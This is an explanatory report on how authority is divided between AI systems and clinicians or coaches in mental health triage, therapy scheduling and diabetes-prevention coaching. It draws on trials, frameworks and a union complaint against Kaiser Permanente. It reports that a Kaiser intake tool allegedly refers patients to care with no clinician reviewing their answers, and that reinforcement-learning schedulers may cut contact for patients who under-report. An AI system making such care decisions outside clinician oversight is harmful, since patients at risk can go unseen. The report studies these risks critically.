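# Who Decides: Dividing Authority Between AI Systems and Professionals in Health Coaching and Mental Health Care

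## The decisions in a course of care and the degrees of AI authority over them

Health coaching and mental health care both work largely through conversation. Health coaches help people change habits such as diet, exercise and sleep, while psychologists, psychiatrists and other mental health professionals diagnose and treat conditions such as depression. Both involve deciding who needs help, what kind, how urgently and for how long. AI systems now take part in many of these decisions. Some only give a professional information to weigh, while others act on their own and a person finds out afterwards, if at all.

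These arrangements differ in who has decision authority, the power to put a choice about a person's care into effect rather than only inform or recommend it. A clinic or company delegates a decision to an AI system when it lets the system's choice take effect without a person approving that case first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability together. In health care the three can be split, so that software makes a choice and a clinician later has to answer for it.

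### One course of care

Denise, an invented patient, is a 54-year-old bus driver. A routine blood test shows that she has prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above the normal range but below the threshold for diabetes, and she tells the nurse that she has felt low for most of the winter. Someone has to decide whether she needs a self-help app, a coach, a therapist or a psychiatrist. Health services call this triage, which means sorting patients by need and urgency. Someone then has to set her goals, deciding whether to begin with walking, food or sleep and how much to ask of her in the first week. Every conversation then involves dozens of small choices about what to say next, such as whether to ask about the quarrel with her daughter she just mentioned or return to the food diary.

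If the low mood turns out to be depression, someone must choose a treatment, decide whether it should include medication, and later decide whether to change the dose or renew the prescription. One evening Denise may write that her family would be better off without her, and that message needs a response within minutes. Care may end when a professional decides that she is well enough, or it may end without anyone's decision when she stops opening the app.

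Researchers have tried AI at most points along this course. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Ni and Jia, 2025) covers 36 studies across screening, treatment, follow-up, prevention and clinician training. The tools were mostly used for support, monitoring and self-management, and seldom as standalone treatments. The review stops at January 2024, before most of today's conversational systems came out.

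Denise's case involves a health coach and a licensed clinician. A health coach usually has no licence to diagnose or treat. A licensed clinician is a psychologist, psychiatrist, counsellor, social worker or other professional whom the state authorises to do both. Coaching starts from the client's own aims and assumes that she is well enough to pursue them. Psychotherapy treats distress or a disorder by a recognised method, and the therapist takes on a duty to notice danger. Coaches and therapists both set goals, agree on homework and ask open questions, so a page of transcript may not show which kind of work is being done. A coach who hears that Denise's poor sleep comes with hopelessness should refer her to a clinician. A conversation with a chatbot can move from step counts to hopelessness in a single evening without anyone noticing that it has gone beyond coaching.

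Much of the software in this field borrows from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment in which a person learns to notice and test the thoughts that contribute to her distress. She also changes what she does day by day, often through written exercises between sessions. CBT's regular structure makes it comparatively easy to turn into a program. The older programs are rule-based chatbots, which follow a decision tree and reply with lines that people wrote in advance. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text, generates its replies instead. A clinic can read every line a rule-based chatbot might send before Denise sees any of them, but it can only test samples of what an LLM might send.

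### The steps within a decision

A decision that seems like a single act usually has several steps, and a different party can be in charge of each. Six steps are enough for most purposes: gathering information, proposing options, recommending one, authorising it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. The table follows two of Denise's decisions through these steps.

| Step | Weekly walking target | Antidepressant dose |
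|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Her phone counts steps | Software collects mood scores; the psychiatrist interviews her |
| Proposing options | Software offers 4,000 or 5,000 steps a day, or two swims a week | Software lists the options: keep, raise or switch |
| Recommending | Software favours 5,000 steps | The psychiatrist, who may consult the software's suggestion |
| Authorising | Denise accepts the target | The psychiatrist prescribes and Denise consents |
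| Carrying out | Software sets the target and sends reminders | A pharmacist dispenses; Denise takes the tablets |
| Monitoring | Software tracks steps; her coach looks in once a month | Software sends a weekly questionnaire; the psychiatrist reads worrying answers |

Software handles most of the steps for the walking target, but Denise authorises it, as clients in coaching normally do. For the dose, software contributes to the first and last steps, and a professional handles those in between. Decision authority lies with whoever authorises the decision, though the earlier steps shape it. For example, a psychiatrist who chooses from three options offered by software has not considered a fourth that it left out.

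The idea of automating a decision piece by piece comes from engineering. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Designers can automate each function to a different level within the same system, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model has no separate place for approving a decision or checking it afterwards, but economists have studied both. Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the losses survive partly because their contracts separate ratifying and monitoring a decision from initiating and implementing it. Denise bears the losses in her own care, and if one system proposes a dose, approves it, orders it and reports on how well it worked, nobody independent is in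 a position to catch a mistake.

The economists' remedy is harder to apply to conversation. *From symptoms to function*, a proposal for recording therapy with people who have severe mental illness, divides even a therapist's next remark into steps: a cue, a hypothesis about what lies behind it, a threshold for acting, the move itself, a safeguard and a later recheck. Nobody has yet validated the scheme, and a person would still make the final decision. A chatbot in live conversation gets from cue to reply in seconds, so a person can approve each reply only if Denise is willing to wait.

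### Three schemes for classifying AI in therapy

*A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (Imel, Creed and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into four categories by the work the software does. Category A covers scripted systems, in which people write the content and an algorithm selects from it. In Category B, AI reviews human therapists' sessions and gives them ratings or feedback. In Category C, AI suggests phrasing or interventions while the therapist delivers the care. In Category D, AI generates its own replies and treats the patient directly.

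Srikumar compares the range to automation in cars, from driver assistance to full self-driving. In the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?*, he asks why anyone would deploy the riskiest version when lighter tools, such as note-taking, already help. Imel makes a similar case for evaluation and training tools. He co-founded Lyssn, which develops AI-based quality-improvement programs for behavioural health services, so he has a commercial interest in tools close to Category B.

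The categories help a clinic identify which technology it is buying, but they are less useful for determining how much authority that technology has. A Category B rating could be a private note to the therapist or grounds for dismissing her. Category D covers both a chatbot that a clinician watches closely and one that nobody watches. The university describes it as operating "possibly with supervision", whereas *The Therabot Is In*, an Association for Psychological Science teaching column on the same framework, assumes that some human oversight remains. The four categories also cover only the therapy itself, not Denise's level of care, her prescription or any stay in hospital.

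Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, reject the comparison with driving. A passenger in a self-driving car can sit back, but a patient in therapy has to do much of the work herself, so good therapeutic software should make her more active. Their taxonomy ranks systems by technical ability in five levels:

- Level 1 systems have knowledge, of the sort that a written exam tests.
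- Level 2 systems can carry out a single technique, such as questioning an unhelpful belief, through one coherent session.
- Level 3 systems connect sessions over weeks and need continuous human oversight.
- Level 4 systems could manage most of a standard course of treatment over months, with a therapist stepping in for crises and unusual cases.
- Level 5 systems could technically deliver complete therapy. Schuster and colleagues regard this level as purely hypothetical with current technology.

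The taxonomy is more precise than the Utah scheme about what a system can do over time, though Schuster and colleagues add that high ability does not necessarily make patients better. The taxonomy omits prescribing and clinical decision support, which is software that gives professionals information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. It also does not record how much authority a system has in practice. Schuster and colleagues point out that a fairly simple system can operate with great autonomy towards patients. They cite a survey of 2,000 people in Ukraine in which 2.8% had turned to LLMs for psychological support, compared with 3.9% who had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist. People had started using these LLMs without a clinic assessing the models and giving them a role.

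In *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare*, Ruan, Hu and colleagues (2026) recommend that clinicians keep final authority and accountability for all clinical decisions, while AI takes on data analysis and administration. They would require the AI's reasoning to be open to scrutiny and patients to give informed consent to its use. In their example, software condenses a depressed patient's records, lab results and questionnaires into a short brief with risk factors and treatment options. The clinician reads it before the session and can then spend the whole session on the patient. They would prohibit autonomous therapeutic AI and autonomous responses to a crisis, and they cite an Illinois law that already forbids AI from making independent therapeutic decisions.

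Their model specifies who has authority, but only for care in which a clinician is present. Ruan and colleagues begin by observing that most people with a mental health disorder lack adequate support, yet the model offers little to someone waiting for a first appointment. It does not include health coaches. It also does not assign degrees of AI authority to small decisions, so a system that moves a breathing exercise from morning to evening would need either a clinician's approval or an argument that the change is not clinical.

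### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person approves each AI output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts on its own while people monitor it, handle flagged cases and can stop it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* makes nearly the same distinction. In its on-the-loop arrangement, the tool acts without prior review, staff check selected actions soon afterwards, and uncertain or exceptional cases are handed to a person, which is called escalation. The paper also describes silent deployment, in which the AI has no authority because the software runs in the background and staff never see its outputs while they are giving care.

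Writers do not use these phrases consistently. Schuster and colleagues call their Level 4 "human in the loop", but therapists at that level intervene only now and then, which is on the loop by the definition above. Ruan and colleagues use the same words for a clinician who decides everything. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, confirms that the field lacks standard terms and reports a longer list from Singh and Szajnfarber, which includes a human over the loop, who sets a system's goals and limits, and a human under the loop, whose behaviour the system influences. Denise is under the loop whenever a reminder gets her out for a walk. Having a reviewer in the loop also guarantees little if she has no time to question what she approves.

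A single label for a system's autonomy therefore omits much about who decides what. A clinic might describe Denise's app as "semi-autonomous with human oversight" when the vendor fixed weight loss as the goal before she enrolled, her coach can pause the messages but cannot change the goal, and a psychologist who has never met her signs the monthly safety report. These arrangements fit the label, but a reader could not infer them from it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), writing mainly about medical robots in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, recommend making explicit who started a task, who approved an escalation, who stepped in when something went wrong and who remained accountable. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* does some of this by grading each task instead of the whole device and listing delegated authority separately from the amount of oversight.

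Accountability is the most likely of these to become separated from authority. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* reports a common theme in analyses from the European Union, Britain and the United States, which is that clinicians remain responsible for clinical decisions even where AI plays a substantial part. A clinician can then be answerable for an outcome she had little power to change. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* proposes that clinicians answer for their judgement, developers for design and defects, and the organisations that deploy a system for training, workflow and monitoring. It does not claim that European law already works this way.

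### Four features that bear on delegation

Whether a decision can go to an AI system depends more on the decision than on the system's general ability. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that matter for delegation, including criticality, reversibility, verifiability and contextuality. Applied to care, these four become questions about how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how soon it would show, and whether the system has the information the decision needs. The third question is narrower than verifiability, which concerns how difficult and resource-intensive it is to check a result. In care the delay matters most, because a mistake that goes unnoticed for three months can do harm throughout that time.

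In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) used a different set of factors to explain which tasks people prefer to hand over to AI: a person's motivation for doing the task, its difficulty, its risk and the person's trust in the AI. Preference is a poor guide to safety, since Denise might gladly confide in a chatbot that is bad at recognising danger. But people may want to keep a decision for themselves even when software would make it well, and the earlier four features miss this.

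A walking reminder does well on all four. If it arrives at a bad moment, Denise can ignore it, and the software can choose another time tomorrow. Her step count shows within hours whether she went. Most of what the system needs, such as the hour and her recent activity, is already on her phone. It may not know that she has twisted her ankle, but she can tell it or switch the reminder off. Harm builds up only through repetition. A month of badly timed messages may lead her to mute the app and miss the useful ones as well. Occasionally checking how many users have muted it is probably enough supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also recommends matching oversight to risk, with audits after the fact for some administrative tasks and firm control points before diagnostic or therapeutic decisions.

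Suppose instead that Denise has sent the message about her family being better off without her, and someone must decide whether she needs a hospital bed tonight. If she needs one and doesn't get it, she may die. An unnecessary admission may take away some days of liberty, some wages, and her willingness to be honest the next time anyone asks, and a later discharge cannot restore these. Errors are also hard to detect. If she goes into hospital and stays safe, nobody learns whether she would have been safe at home, so the system gets no clear feedback to improve from. The software also lacks much of the relevant information, such as how she looks and speaks in the room, whether her daughter can stay the night, what is in the medicine cabinet, and whether the ward has space.

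On these grounds a licensed clinician should authorise the decision either way, even when it is to leave Denise at home. Software can still pick out the message, assemble her history and alert the clinician on duty without asking anyone's permission, because a needless alert takes a few minutes and a mistaken all-clear could do far more harm. The decision is harder to assign when a service has no clinician on duty. Reserving it for a person then means that Denise waits, and the service has accepted the risks of that wait on her behalf by leaving the post empty.

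## Allocating human time: triage at intake and weekly adjustment

A service with too few clinicians has to ration their time. At intake, someone decides whether Denise gets an app, a few short calls or twenty sessions with a therapist. Each week during treatment, someone decides whether she still needs as much help as she is getting. Software now takes part in both decisions. A mistake at intake is harder to correct than one in a weekly decision, because she may not see anyone for weeks afterwards.

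### Stepped and stratified care

Services that treat depression often allocate care in one of two ways. In stepped care, most patients start with the least intensive treatment known to work for their condition and move to a more intensive one if it doesn't help. In stratified care, the service first estimates how severe and complex each patient's needs are, then chooses the initial treatment to match. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a clinical guideline on depression, accepts both as effective and cost-effective.

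Under stepped care Denise would probably begin with guided self-help, which means CBT exercises and short calls from a practitioner. This saves therapists' time, and if the first step is too light, she can be moved up as long as somebody checks whether she is improving. In the German trial in *Cost-effectiveness of guideline-based stepped and collaborative care versus treatment as usual*, the rule was to recommend a more intensive treatment if a patient's depression had not improved by at least 20% since the last contact. But some patients spend weeks on a first step that was never going to be enough, and some of them give up.

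Stratified care spares them those weeks if the prediction is good. If it is poor, people with mild problems take up scarce therapy places while others wait. Clinicians can make the prediction themselves, but a large service can also build a statistical model from the outcomes of thousands of past patients.

### An algorithm beside the assessing clinician

Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, tested such a model in four services in northern England. The services belonged to the national talking-therapy programme, which used stepped care and received more than a million referrals a year. The researchers randomised 30 clinicians who assessed patients by telephone, 15 to each method. All of them interviewed patients for about 40 minutes and typed the same information into an application. For half of the clinicians, the application also returned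 a recommendation.

The algorithm used scores for depression, anxiety, daily functioning and personality traits, together with employment status, race and ethnicity, to calculate the probability that a patient's symptoms would fully remit after treatment. It classed patients with a poorer outlook as complex and recommended high-intensity treatment, which meant up to 20 one-hour sessions of psychotherapy. It recommended up to eight half-hour sessions of supported self-help for standard cases. Separate rules sent people with certain conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, directly to psychotherapy, as national guidelines already advised.

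The clinician then discussed the recommendation with the patient and recorded a final decision, which matched the recommendation for 523 of 583 patients (about 90%).

Delgadillo and colleagues measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form scored from 0 to 27. They counted a patient as recovered if the score fell by at least six points and ended below ten. In the stratified group 52.3% recovered, compared with 45.1% in the stepped group. Stratified care cost about £105 more per patient. Recovery from anxiety did not clearly differ between the groups, and about 31% of patients dropped out of each.

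This is weaker support for the algorithm than it first appears. The researchers had expected complex cases to gain most, since the algorithm was designed to identify them. But 39.4% of complex cases recovered in the stratified group and 33.8% in the stepped group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clear gain was among standard cases. The share of patients who had psychotherapy also almost doubled, from 29% to 57%, and Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the extra therapy may explain the benefit, regardless of which patients received it.

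The study's counts make this explanation more plausible. In the stratified group, 286 patients went directly to psychotherapy, but the algorithm had classed only 160 as complex. So at least 126 standard cases skipped the lower step, either because of the guideline rules or because clinician and patient chose to. To find out whether the matching itself helps, a trial would have to give both groups the same number of therapy places and use the algorithm to assign those places in only one group.

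Clinicians with the algorithm contributed 583 patients to the trial and those without it contributed 368, though both groups had the same average weekly hours for assessment. Delgadillo and colleagues attribute the gap to the time that clinicians without the algorithm, who used stepped care, spent consulting colleagues and supervisors about where to send patients. Clinicians with the algorithm still made the final decision, but apparently with fewer second opinions from people.

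### Chatbots that take the referral

Limbic Access is used earlier, before any clinician has spoken to the patient. It is a chatbot on a service's website through which people refer themselves for treatment. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, an observational study of services in the same English programme, reports that the chatbot collects contact details, eligibility information, and questionnaires on depression, anxiety and functioning that services do not usually ask for at referral. The chatbot attaches the answers to the patient's referral record, so the clinician has them before the assessment.

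In an evaluation by Rollwage and colleagues, summarised by Ni and Jia, patients who came through the chatbot waited less time for assessment and treatment, dropped out less often and recovered more often. The shorter waits make sense if clinicians no longer spend the first part of an assessment on forms. The higher recovery rate is harder to credit to the chatbot, because patients were not randomly assigned to it, and people who are comfortable typing their symptoms into a website may differ from those who are not. Some of the researchers had also developed and sold the product.

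*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (2026) describes a tool that infers the patient's most likely diagnoses and uses them to guide its questions. It then writes a report with a risk level into the health record, and it can send the service a crisis alert. The clinician still conducts the assessment, but she starts from a summary organised around the diagnoses the tool inferred. The study examines how clinicians fare with the tool, so it doesn't establish whether patients reach the right level of care more often.

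### The complaint against Kaiser Permanente

In England the chatbot hands the patient to a clinician who makes the decision. In California, Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer that also provides care, uses an online "E-Visit" for anxiety and depression. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026), which represents many of Kaiser's therapists, alleges that the tool refers patients to different levels of care with no licensed clinician reviewing their answers, and that this breaks state law. The union complained to California's health-plan regulator and the US Department of Labor on 20 July 2026.

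Its main evidence consists of screenshots from four occasions on which members completed the questionnaire, each time with a different severity of symptoms.

| Severity | Depression score | Anxiety score | What the tool offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 1 | Stress-management support, self-care apps or health classes, with the option of contacting a local clinic |
| Mild | 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, an outside company |
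| Moderate | 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| Severe | 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, another outside company, or therapy at Kaiser |

In the last and most troubling case, the member chose the worst answer to all eight depression questions and all seven anxiety questions, giving the maximum scores of 24 and 21. The tool responded with two links for booking therapy and, according to the union, no indication of how soon the appointment would be. The depression questions come from the PHQ-9 but leave out the ninth, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Instead, an opening page tells people with thoughts of harming themselves to call their local clinic. This safeguard depends on patients recognising that they are at risk, and Denise might not describe her belief that her family would be better off without her as a thought of harming herself.

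Kaiser disputes the union's account. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity" (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026). She added that licensed professionals still make the clinical decisions, and that patients can reach a person by calling a number shown during the E-Visit. In a December 2025 article, Kaiser wrote that a health professional reviews members' answers and that a reply follows within four hours. The union cites the timestamps on its screenshots as proof that the referrals appear immediately.

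Kaiser's denial and the union's main allegation could both be true. A fixed table that links score ranges to referrals is not AI in the usual sense, but it can determine what a patient is offered before any clinician sees her answers.

Less has been established than the complaint alleges. The state regulator confirmed to CalMatters in July that it was investigating, but it did not report a finding. The screenshots show what the tool displayed on four occasions, but not whether a clinician later read the answers and called the patient. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist on the union's bargaining committee, says that patients now reach her in a worse state because the new system wrongly classified them as able to wait. Her account is first-hand, but CalMatters reports no figures to support it, and the union was negotiating a contract at the time. Kaiser's earlier record is better documented.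 Kaiser Permanente's *April 28, 2026 Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026) dates its settlement with the regulator over behavioural health care to October 2023, and CalMatters reports that it included a $50 million fine. That settlement concerned delays in care, so it does not show what the E-Visit does.

The complaint also describes triage by telephone. Licensed clinicians used to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each call. Since January 2024, the union says, clerical staff have asked scripted questions in calls of under three minutes, and an algorithm has determined where the caller goes. If that account is right, the clerical staff have hardly more authority over the referral than the web form has.

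Putting a clinician back into every intake would also delay care for some patients. Benjamin Eichert, the union's director of public policy, told the Los Angeles Times (*As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*) that intake and screening are where AI has spread fastest in mental health care. The industry group TechNet objected that SB 903, a California bill that would restrict such uses, would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients get care sooner. A service could avoid most of the bottleneck by letting software book therapy for anyone who scores above a low threshold and having a clinician review the people the software would send to apps and classes. Someone wrongly sent to an app may never see a professional who could notice the mistake, while an unnecessary first appointment wastes an hour.

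### Adjusting contact from week to week

Once treatment has begun, the service can see whether it is working. AI-CBT-CP (AI-supported CBT for chronic pain), a programme at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, used this information to decide how much of a therapist's time each patient received. Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) set out the plan in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*.

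Treatment lasts ten weeks, and every patient begins with a full-length call from a therapist. Patients wear a pedometer, and each day an automated system calls them to enter that day's step count on the keypad. They also rate how far pain has interfered with their lives and how much they have practised the week's coping skill. On Monday morning the therapist receives a list of each patient's session type for that week, and the schedule is final by noon.

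The program that draws up the list uses reinforcement learning, a method by which software learns from the results of its earlier choices which action to take next. Three terms describe such a program:

- The state is what the program knows about the patient when it chooses, such as his recent skill practice and how well he is functioning.
- The actions are the choices open to it. Here they were a 45-minute call with the therapist, a 15-minute call, or a recorded session in which the patient hears a few minutes of feedback that the therapist has taped for him.
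- The reward is the number it tries to increase. The original plan was to use step counts alone. According to Piette, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*, the trial used both steps and pain-related interference.

The choice of reward matters a great deal because the program has no other measure of how well a patient is doing. If the reward were based only on steps, the program would count a man who walked further as a success even if he was sleeping badly and dreading each day.

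The learning algorithm was LinUCB, which online companies use to choose what to show each visitor. In its standard form it gives every action *a* a score and picks the highest:

score(*a*) = θₐ·x + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the patient's state. The first term is the action's predicted reward, calculated with weights θₐ learned from earlier weeks and other patients. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by α. Aₐ records the states in which the program has already tried the action, so the bonus shrinks as experience builds up.

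Ray, an invented veteran, is in his fifth week. He walks a little more than he did a month ago and practises his relaxation exercise on most days. Suppose, for simplicity, that the program keeps a separate tally for patients in his state, that rewards run from 0 to 100, and that α is 20. The bonus is then 20/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier tries.

| Option | Earlier tries | Expected reward | Bonus | Score |
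|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45-minute call | 99 | 62 | 2 | 64 |
| 15-minute call | 24 | 61 | 4 | 65 |
| Recorded session | 15 | 55 | 5 | 60 |

Ray gets the short call. The long call has a slightly higher estimated reward for him, but the program has tried short calls less often, and the bonus more than makes up the difference. If his reward that week is 70, the estimate for short calls rises to about 61.3. If it is 30, the estimate drops to 59.8 and the next patient in the same state gets the long call. Choosing the short call lowers Ray's expected reward by one point so that the program can make better choices for later patients. Piette and colleagues describe their program as shifting the probability of each option, so chance would also have affected the choice in a real week.

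### Results of the pain trial

*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022) compared this arrangement with ten 45-minute telephone sessions in 278 veterans with chronic back pain. It was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is no worse than the standard one, within a margin fixed in advance. The researchers planned a margin of two points on a 24-item disability questionnaire, which they regarded as the smallest clinically significant difference.

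At three months, the AI-supported treatment was noninferior to standard treatment and had used less than half as much therapist time. At six months, 37% of its patients had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of those in standard treatment. For pain intensity, the figures were 29% and 17%. University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids* adds that 82% of the AI group completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% of the others. These completion rates are not quite comparable, because a recorded session is easier to complete than a 45-minute conversation.

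The trial is good evidence that this package can save therapists' time without making patients' pain-related disability worse. It tells us less about the learning algorithm, because patients in the AI group also received a daily automated call about their walking, pain and skills, and the standard group did not. Those calls may have kept people practising, or shorter sessions may have been easier to fit into a week. A third group with the same daily calls, but with session lengths set by a simple rule or at random, would have separated these effects from the algorithm's.

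The trial's plan also excluded people who were suicidal, psychotic or severely depressed, so the results can't be used to decide whether to cut contact with Denise on the evening she writes about her family.

*Dataset #2 for Piette et al, Data in Brief* (Piette, 2022) contains weekly reward scores and the program's choices, so other researchers can examine how it allocated sessions. The closest thing to a replication is the same group's PowerED programme, which applied the method to opioid misuse. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to personalise weight-loss coaching, as *Supporting Adolescent Engagement with Artificial Intelligence–Driven Digital Health Behavior Change Interventions* mentions briefly.

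Large trials still tend to give each patient one format from start to finish. I.M. Matters' *Online CBT improved high-impact chronic pain* (2025) describes one in which 2,331 patients received eight CBT-based sessions with a health coach, a self-guided online programme, or usual care. Such a trial can compare the average effects of the coach and the software, but it does not test how to decide partway through which patients should switch between them.

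### Who could overrule the program

Piette and colleagues call the program's weekly choices "recommendations," which suggests that someone could reject them. Their plan gives that power to a panel of experts in pain, CBT and automated calls. The panel could set limits on the program before the trial began, and it met every three months, or sooner if a concern arose. One example was a rule giving two hour-long sessions to any patient whose activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row, whatever the program would otherwise have chosen.

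The plan does not mention any way for a therapist to change an individual patient's session. It does include a check that every live session came within 15% of its assigned length, with corrective feedback to keep therapists from drifting. A therapist who sensed that Ray needed another half-hour would have broken protocol by staying on the line. There was a good scientific reason for this, since the trial could not have tested the assigned lengths if therapists had ignored them. Still, the program had authority over how long Ray and his therapist talked, while the therapist kept authority over what they discussed. The panel was on the loop, supervising the system as a whole.

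A clinic that adopted the program would not need to be so strict. It could let therapists use their discretion to lengthen a session but not to shorten one.

### Patients who report little

The main objection to such a system is that it may save staff time by underserving people who report little. Some stop answering the daily calls. Others answer but play down their symptoms, which Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters is common in people with depression. In either case, the program may reduce their contact with staff who might have noticed that something was wrong.

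One reply is that the saved time could help other patients. When Piette and colleagues planned the trial, half of the department's facilities had no psychological services for pain, so an hour that one patient did not need could give another patient a first session. This holds only if the service uses the saved hours for other patients. The trial measured therapists' time, and a manager could instead use the saving to employ fewer therapists.

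How a program handles missing data affects how much care patients get when they stop reporting. AI-CBT-CP treated missing reports as a reason for more care. It moved patients with missing reports to shorter sessions more slowly, and in the extreme case kept them on full-length calls throughout. The program was also meant to treat implausible jumps in step counts as missing data. If a patient missed more than half of the calls over two weeks, a member of the research team phoned to find out why.

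PowerED did the reverse. It served 228 patients who had reported some misuse of opioid painkillers and had recently left one of two emergency departments in Michigan. Each week for 12 weeks, the program chose between a brief recorded message, a longer one and a 20-minute call with a counsellor. If a patient did not answer one week, the program relied on the last week for which it had data, so someone who reported a good week and then stopped answering still appeared to be doing well. This mattered because patients answered only 51% of the automated calls, compared with 88% in the pain trial.

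Patients who understate their problems are harder to protect, as PowerED shows. Its reward was a weekly risk score from 1 to 7, and anyone who reported taking no opioid pills received the best possible score. That was the score in 81% of the weeks with data. When the program predicted equal scores after a counsellor's call and after a recording, it chose the recording. It therefore had little basis for assigning a counsellor's call to a patient who concealed his pill use.

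Over about two and a half years, the share of live calls dropped from 33.5% to 16.4%, while self-reported risk fell, mainly among patients with the most misuse at enrolment. Piette and colleagues take this as a sign that the program had learned to target counsellors' time. But the analysis has no comparison group, because it covers only patients who received the programme, and the researchers acknowledge that some patients probably understated their risk. The program chose a live call in 21% of its decisions about the highest-risk patients, the same share as for those with the lowest risk, because it allocated counsellors' time by how much it predicted they would change the reported score. Stratified care instead gives more help to patients with a worse outlook, so the two principles allocate help differently whenever the sickest patients respond least.

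Piette and colleagues describe both programs' rewards as based on patients' reports, not on time saved, and PowerED saved time through its rule about ties. A service under financial pressure could also subtract a fixed number of points for every minute of a therapist's time. In Ray's case, a deduction of 0.1 points per minute would leave the short call ahead, with 63.5 points against 60 for the recording and 59.5 for the long call. At 0.4 points per minute, the recording would win with 60 points against 59 for the short call, although its predicted result for him is six points worse. Whoever sets the deduction is deciding how much more pain a patient may have in order to save an hour of a therapist's time, yet Ray's therapist would see only a different entry on Monday's list. A service that uses such a deduction should name the person responsible for it and tell its clinicians how large it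 is.

Changing the reward cannot help a patient whose reports are misleading, because any reward built from those reports will be misleading too. A minimum contact rule can help such a patient if it follows a fixed schedule. The panel's example, which triggers contact after a 20% fall in activity, protects people who report getting worse. Requiring a 15-minute call after every two recorded sessions would also reach people who report doing well.

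Such a rule would take little therapist time. If the program would otherwise leave a patient on recordings from the second week to the tenth, he would get short calls in weeks four, seven and ten. With the opening session, that makes 90 minutes of live contact, compared with 450 in the standard course. The therapist's power to lengthen sessions would also add little time if she used it about as often as Delgadillo's clinicians departed from their algorithm. Replacing a recording with a 45-minute call one week in ten would add about 40 minutes per patient over the nine weeks.

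## Health coaching run by software or by a human coach

In the veterans' pain trial, software decided how long a therapist and a patient would talk each week, but a therapist still phoned the patient. Some health coaching programmes have no human coach. Software sets the goals, tracks the client's progress and decides when to send encouragement. Such a programme might suit Denise, whose driving shifts make a weekly appointment hard to keep. A large randomised trial has tested one in people with her condition.

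### What a coach decides

The standard lifestyle treatment for prediabetes in the United States is the Diabetes Prevention Program (DPP), a year-long course on diet, exercise and weight loss. Trained coaches teach it to groups, using a curriculum from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The program has at least 16 sessions in the first six months and six in the second (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*).

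The curriculum supplies the general advice, and the coach decides how to apply it to each person. She helps them choose a goal, then decides how quickly to raise it, what to say after a bad week and how hard to press. Suppose Denise stops going for walks for a fortnight. If her shifts have changed, the coach might suggest another time of day and hold her to it. If Denise is ashamed of having gained weight, the same firmness could make her quit the programme.

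Sweetch, the app in the trial, makes most of these decisions without a coach. It collects steps, sleep, location and calendar entries from the phone, weight from a connected scale, and any meals the user logs. It uses this data to infer what is holding the user back. It treats a crowded calendar, for example, as a lack of opportunity. The app then picks a notification that addresses the obstacle, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts later messages based on whether the user acted on it. The app also sets activity goals and raises them gradually.

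Users can switch the notifications off but cannot change their frequency or timing. Denise could tell a coach that she needs an easier fortnight, but she would have to ignore the app's messages and wait for the algorithm to adapt.

### The Johns Hopkins trial

In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomised 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes in Baltimore, Maryland, and Reading, Pennsylvania. Half were referred to the app and half to one of four human-led programmes, which met remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic. The trial began in October 2021, and the last follow-up was in December 2024.

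According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), the researchers did nothing to encourage either group after the referral. In that respect the trial resembled a busy doctor's referral, although participants paid nothing for the programmes and could earn up to $240 for study visits and wearing an activity monitor.

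The main measure of success was a composite, meaning that a participant could meet it in more than one way. It used HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. A participant succeeded if her HbA1c stayed below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, and if by 12 months she had done at least one of the following:

- lost at least 5% of her weight
- lost at least 4% of her weight and averaged at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week
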